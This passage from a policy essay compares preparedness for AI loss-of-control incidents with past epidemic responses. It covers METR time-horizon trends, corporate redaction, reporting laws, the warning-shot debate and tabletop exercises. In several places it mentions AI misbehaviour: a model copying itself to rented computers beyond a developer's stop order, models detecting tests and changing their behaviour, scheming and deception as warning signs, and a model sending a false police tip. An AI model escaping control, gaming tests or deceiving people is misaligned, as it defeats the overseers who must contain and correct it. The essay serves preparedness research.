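The pilot also suggests that existing agencies could handle part of a biological or cyber crisis but much less of a loss-of-control crisis. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities rated had no substitute, and the team infers that a single gap could make the whole response fail. That inference is probably too strong. When Daegu ran out of hospital beds in 2020, South Korea improvised treatment centres for mild cases. The researchers also assessed only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice,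 and they call the numbers illustrative.

A new crisis can mislead institutions even when it closely resembles an earlier one. OpenAI's new 35-second stop works on computers that OpenAI controls. If a model copied itself to rented computers elsewhere, the stop order would not reach the copy. Some models can also detect tests and change their behaviour, so developers who look only for visible misbehaviour in tests could repeat the mistake of relying on temperature checks against COVID-19.

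### Knowledge inside the companies

Outside investigators depend on AI companies for evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

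Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, and it has no close parallel in epidemics, because a laboratory that publishes a virus's genome does not give away its main product. But readers cannot check METR's conclusions against the missing evidence, and other companies cannot learn from it. Investigators of a serious accident would face the same conflict, and lawsuits would probably be a further reason for secrecy.

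Knowledge inside companies is still useful. OpenAI rewrote its monitoring rules within a month of the attack on Hugging Face, while a legislature might need a year. But in a larger crisis, people outside the company would have to act, and most of them would have no experience of the earlier incidents.

The new reporting laws do not fill this gap. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a report is useful only if the agency receiving it can work out what happened, contain the problem and repair the damage. They imagine an unreleased model copying itself to rented cloud computers. Someone would have to detect it, and an agency would have to take charge and have the legal power to make the cloud company shut the computers down. Taiwan's epidemic law covers the equivalent points in one article. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain has no body responsible for working out, across departments,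 what the government would need to be able to do in an AI crisis.

### How much AI changes between a crisis and a reform

Lessons from AI incidents may go out of date before anyone forgets them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that AI "time horizons" are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set.

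Dividing an interval by 3.6 months gives the number of doublings it contains, and raising two to that number gives the total growth. METR's earlier estimate of the long-run trend was one doubling every six to seven months, so the last column repeats the calculation using seven months.

| Interval | Months | Doublings | Growth | Growth at the slower pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack to early December 2026 | 4.5 | 1.25 | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
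| One year | 12 | 3.3 | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| Signing of Illinois's law to the start of 2028, when audits begin | 18 | 5 | 32 times | 6 times |
| MERS in South Korea to COVID-19 | 56 | 15.6 | About 48,000 times | 256 times |

The bottom row is an illustration, not a forecast. In that row, a one-hour task would become about 24 years of full-time work, and a METR researcher warned in METR (2026) that speculating about horizons of months or years is "fraught". METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that long require people to work together.

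The Illinois row is more useful. If the trend continues, the first auditors will examine models that can do tasks 32 times as long as those available when the governor signed the law. Annual audits at least allow for updates. A rule that lists today's dangerous abilities will become outdated much sooner than one that specifies who may stop a model and who must be told. Similarly, South Korea's emergency procedure for tests remained useful because it did not name a particular virus.

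### Longer tasks and greater danger

The doubling time is fairly reliable as a description of METR's tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the human completion times behind an earlier version and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people's speeds would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which might affect the trend.

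Each doubling of task length also need not add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for them than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

The measure can overstate what AI does in ordinary work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. It compares them with work given to a new employee who doesn't know the project. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's work. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's measure are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long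 as Google's.

At METR's pace, a gap of 33 times is a delay of only about 18 months, if the gap stays constant. Naam argues that it is growing, which would mean that real-world ability is improving more slowly than the trend and institutions have more time. Models are also weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR staff scored AI-designed evaluations and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), although newer models came closer to the required standard than those of a year earlier.

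None of these figures measures danger, because the harm an AI system can do also depends on what it tends to do when nobody is watching, which computers it can reach, who is using it and how well potential victims have prepared. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to the police, which did not require a long time horizon.

The 50% success rate can overstate how useful an AI system is to a hospital that depends on it working almost every time, and understate how useful it is to an attacker who may need it to work only once. If each attempt at an attack has an independent 1% chance of success, 500 attempts give a better than 99% chance of at least one success. We can therefore use the doubling time to judge how quickly rules will become outdated, but not how close a catastrophe is.

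### Acting on early signs

Canada's early risk ratings for COVID-19 reflected only the danger at that moment, and Britain's approach to AI has a similar weakness. Mengesha and colleagues report that the National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or likely to occur less than once in 100,000 years. The national risk register treats AI as a chronic problem that makes other risks worse, which gives officials little reason to plan for a sudden AI emergency.

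Gomez and colleagues give three reasons to escalate an incident before anyone has been hurt: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the cause and the damage. All three could apply to an escaped model. The developer might know that the model had escaped but not what it did next, while a victim might notice a break-in without knowing that an AI system was responsible.

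Slower harms need a different trigger, because some harm from chatbots occurs every day and requiring an alert for each case would produce constant alarms. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which track their normal fraud losses and escalate when losses rise unusually. Companies would first have to count the same things, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not yet do.

A serious loss of control may also begin slowly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* says control would probably not disappear overnight. The institute's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including deception, the manipulation of people and "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to follow instructions. A gradual loss would give officials more time, but no obvious day to act. Taiwan's epidemic law dealt with this problem by letting the health ministry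 decide when to act.

### The debate over warning shots

People who study AI risk call an incident a warning shot if it is small enough to survive but alarming enough that it might change policy. Optimists argue that managing today's harms also builds knowledge that will help with greater ones. OpenAI's faster detection and disclosure in September is a modest example. South Korea also learned from handling small numbers of Zika and MERS patients between its two large outbreaks.

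The flood research is the strongest evidence against optimism, because communities that had improved their defences still suffered when a much larger event came. Near misses can also make people overconfident. If every escape does little damage, managers may trust safeguards that no AI system has seriously tried to defeat.

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares is more pessimistic about governments in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). In 2021, he had advised colleagues to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. His test case was gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more contagious or deadly. COVID-19 had killed millions of people, and only a small group of mostly publicly funded researchers had a direct interest in continuing this work. Even so, by his account, campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". He argued that if governments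 could not agree to ban this research even then, they were unlikely to restrain AI, where far more money is at stake and the danger is harder to explain.

Critics replied that COVID-19 was only one example. They pointed to the responses to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Y2K computer bug, and to the American programme that secured Soviet nuclear weapons. Governments acted in all three cases, and in one they acted before any disaster. A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so matching past successes would not be enough.

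Later events weaken Soares's evidence a little. In May 2025, an American executive order restricted federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and WHO's member states adopted a pandemic agreement. But both came more than five years after COVID-19 appeared, and the United States was already leaving WHO. Soares was wrong if he meant that nothing would change, but a response this slow would be of little use given how fast AI develops.

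His example also covers only the hardest kind of response, in which rivals must agree to give something up. Taiwan and South Korea reformed their epidemic laws to protect their own people and didn't need a rival's agreement. A country can likewise build an AI response team, protect its hospitals and require reports without waiting for others. If safety depends on every leading developer stopping at once, the experience of SARS and MERS is much less encouraging.

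AI companies may also slow down after a warning shot even if government policy doesn't change, as a reader suggested in a comment on Soares's essay. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 fit that prediction fairly well, although they lasted only days or weeks.

Someone also has to recognise the warning. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". A warning shot by definition does little harm, so the same incident can alarm one person and look like a minor bug to another. ChatGPT seemed so significant to the post's writer because they had spent years thinking about what such a system would mean. Doctors in Wuhan who had treated SARS patients had a similar advantage over colleagues who saw only an unusual pneumonia.

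Early AI safety writers often assumed that catastrophe would come without a survivable warning, so they had little reason to plan for one. That assumption now looks weaker, but *Preparing for a warning shot* finds that almost nobody is preparing for warnings, especially ambiguous ones. It concludes that draft laws, trained investigators and agreed questions would be more useful if they were ready before the next incident, because public attention may last only a few weeks.

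### Practice without a disaster

Exercises are the most direct way to gain experience without harm. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a loss-of-control scenario at RAND, an American research organisation. Participants played the president's most senior security advisers and had to recommend a response. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, also held tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with companies in 2024, and in January 2025 it published a playbook for sharing information about such incidents.

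RAND can publish recommendations but cannot rewrite the government's plans, whereas CISA can act on what it learns, as South Korea's laboratory team could in December 2019.

Some governments already use capability-based planning. In 2026 Britain's National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the government's emergency response capabilities, and for the first time a separate team looked for weaknesses in the assessment. Mengesha and colleagues want to add AI scenarios to this process. That would be much less work than creating a new one, although they found that rating capabilities takes a lot of experts' time.

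In the mid-2000s, 12 of the 15 scenarios behind the US federal list of capabilities involved terrorism, so the list favoured that threat. The scenarios stayed the same even as the dangers changed. Governments that plan for AI in this way would need to choose varied scenarios and replace them often, perhaps every year, because the technology is improving so quickly.

Most plans for losing control of AI are still proposals. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for better protection of the files that make up a model and stronger safety cultures at AI companies. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) combines emergency response with testing, monitoring and limits on deployment. The escalation thresholds that Gomez and colleagues designed are also a proposal. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the American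 government promised to include AI in federal incident response, but this promise is weaker evidence of readiness than a completed drill would be.

Companies have adopted more, including OpenAI's central stop order and thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. But their plans cover their own models and computers, and give them no authority over a power company or a foreign ministry.

Governments could follow two of Mengesha and colleagues' suggestions at very little cost by choosing a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis and checking which companies and foreign agencies it could reach quickly. Officials could test both in an afternoon by asking every relevant agency whom it would call if an AI model escaped that night and comparing the answers.
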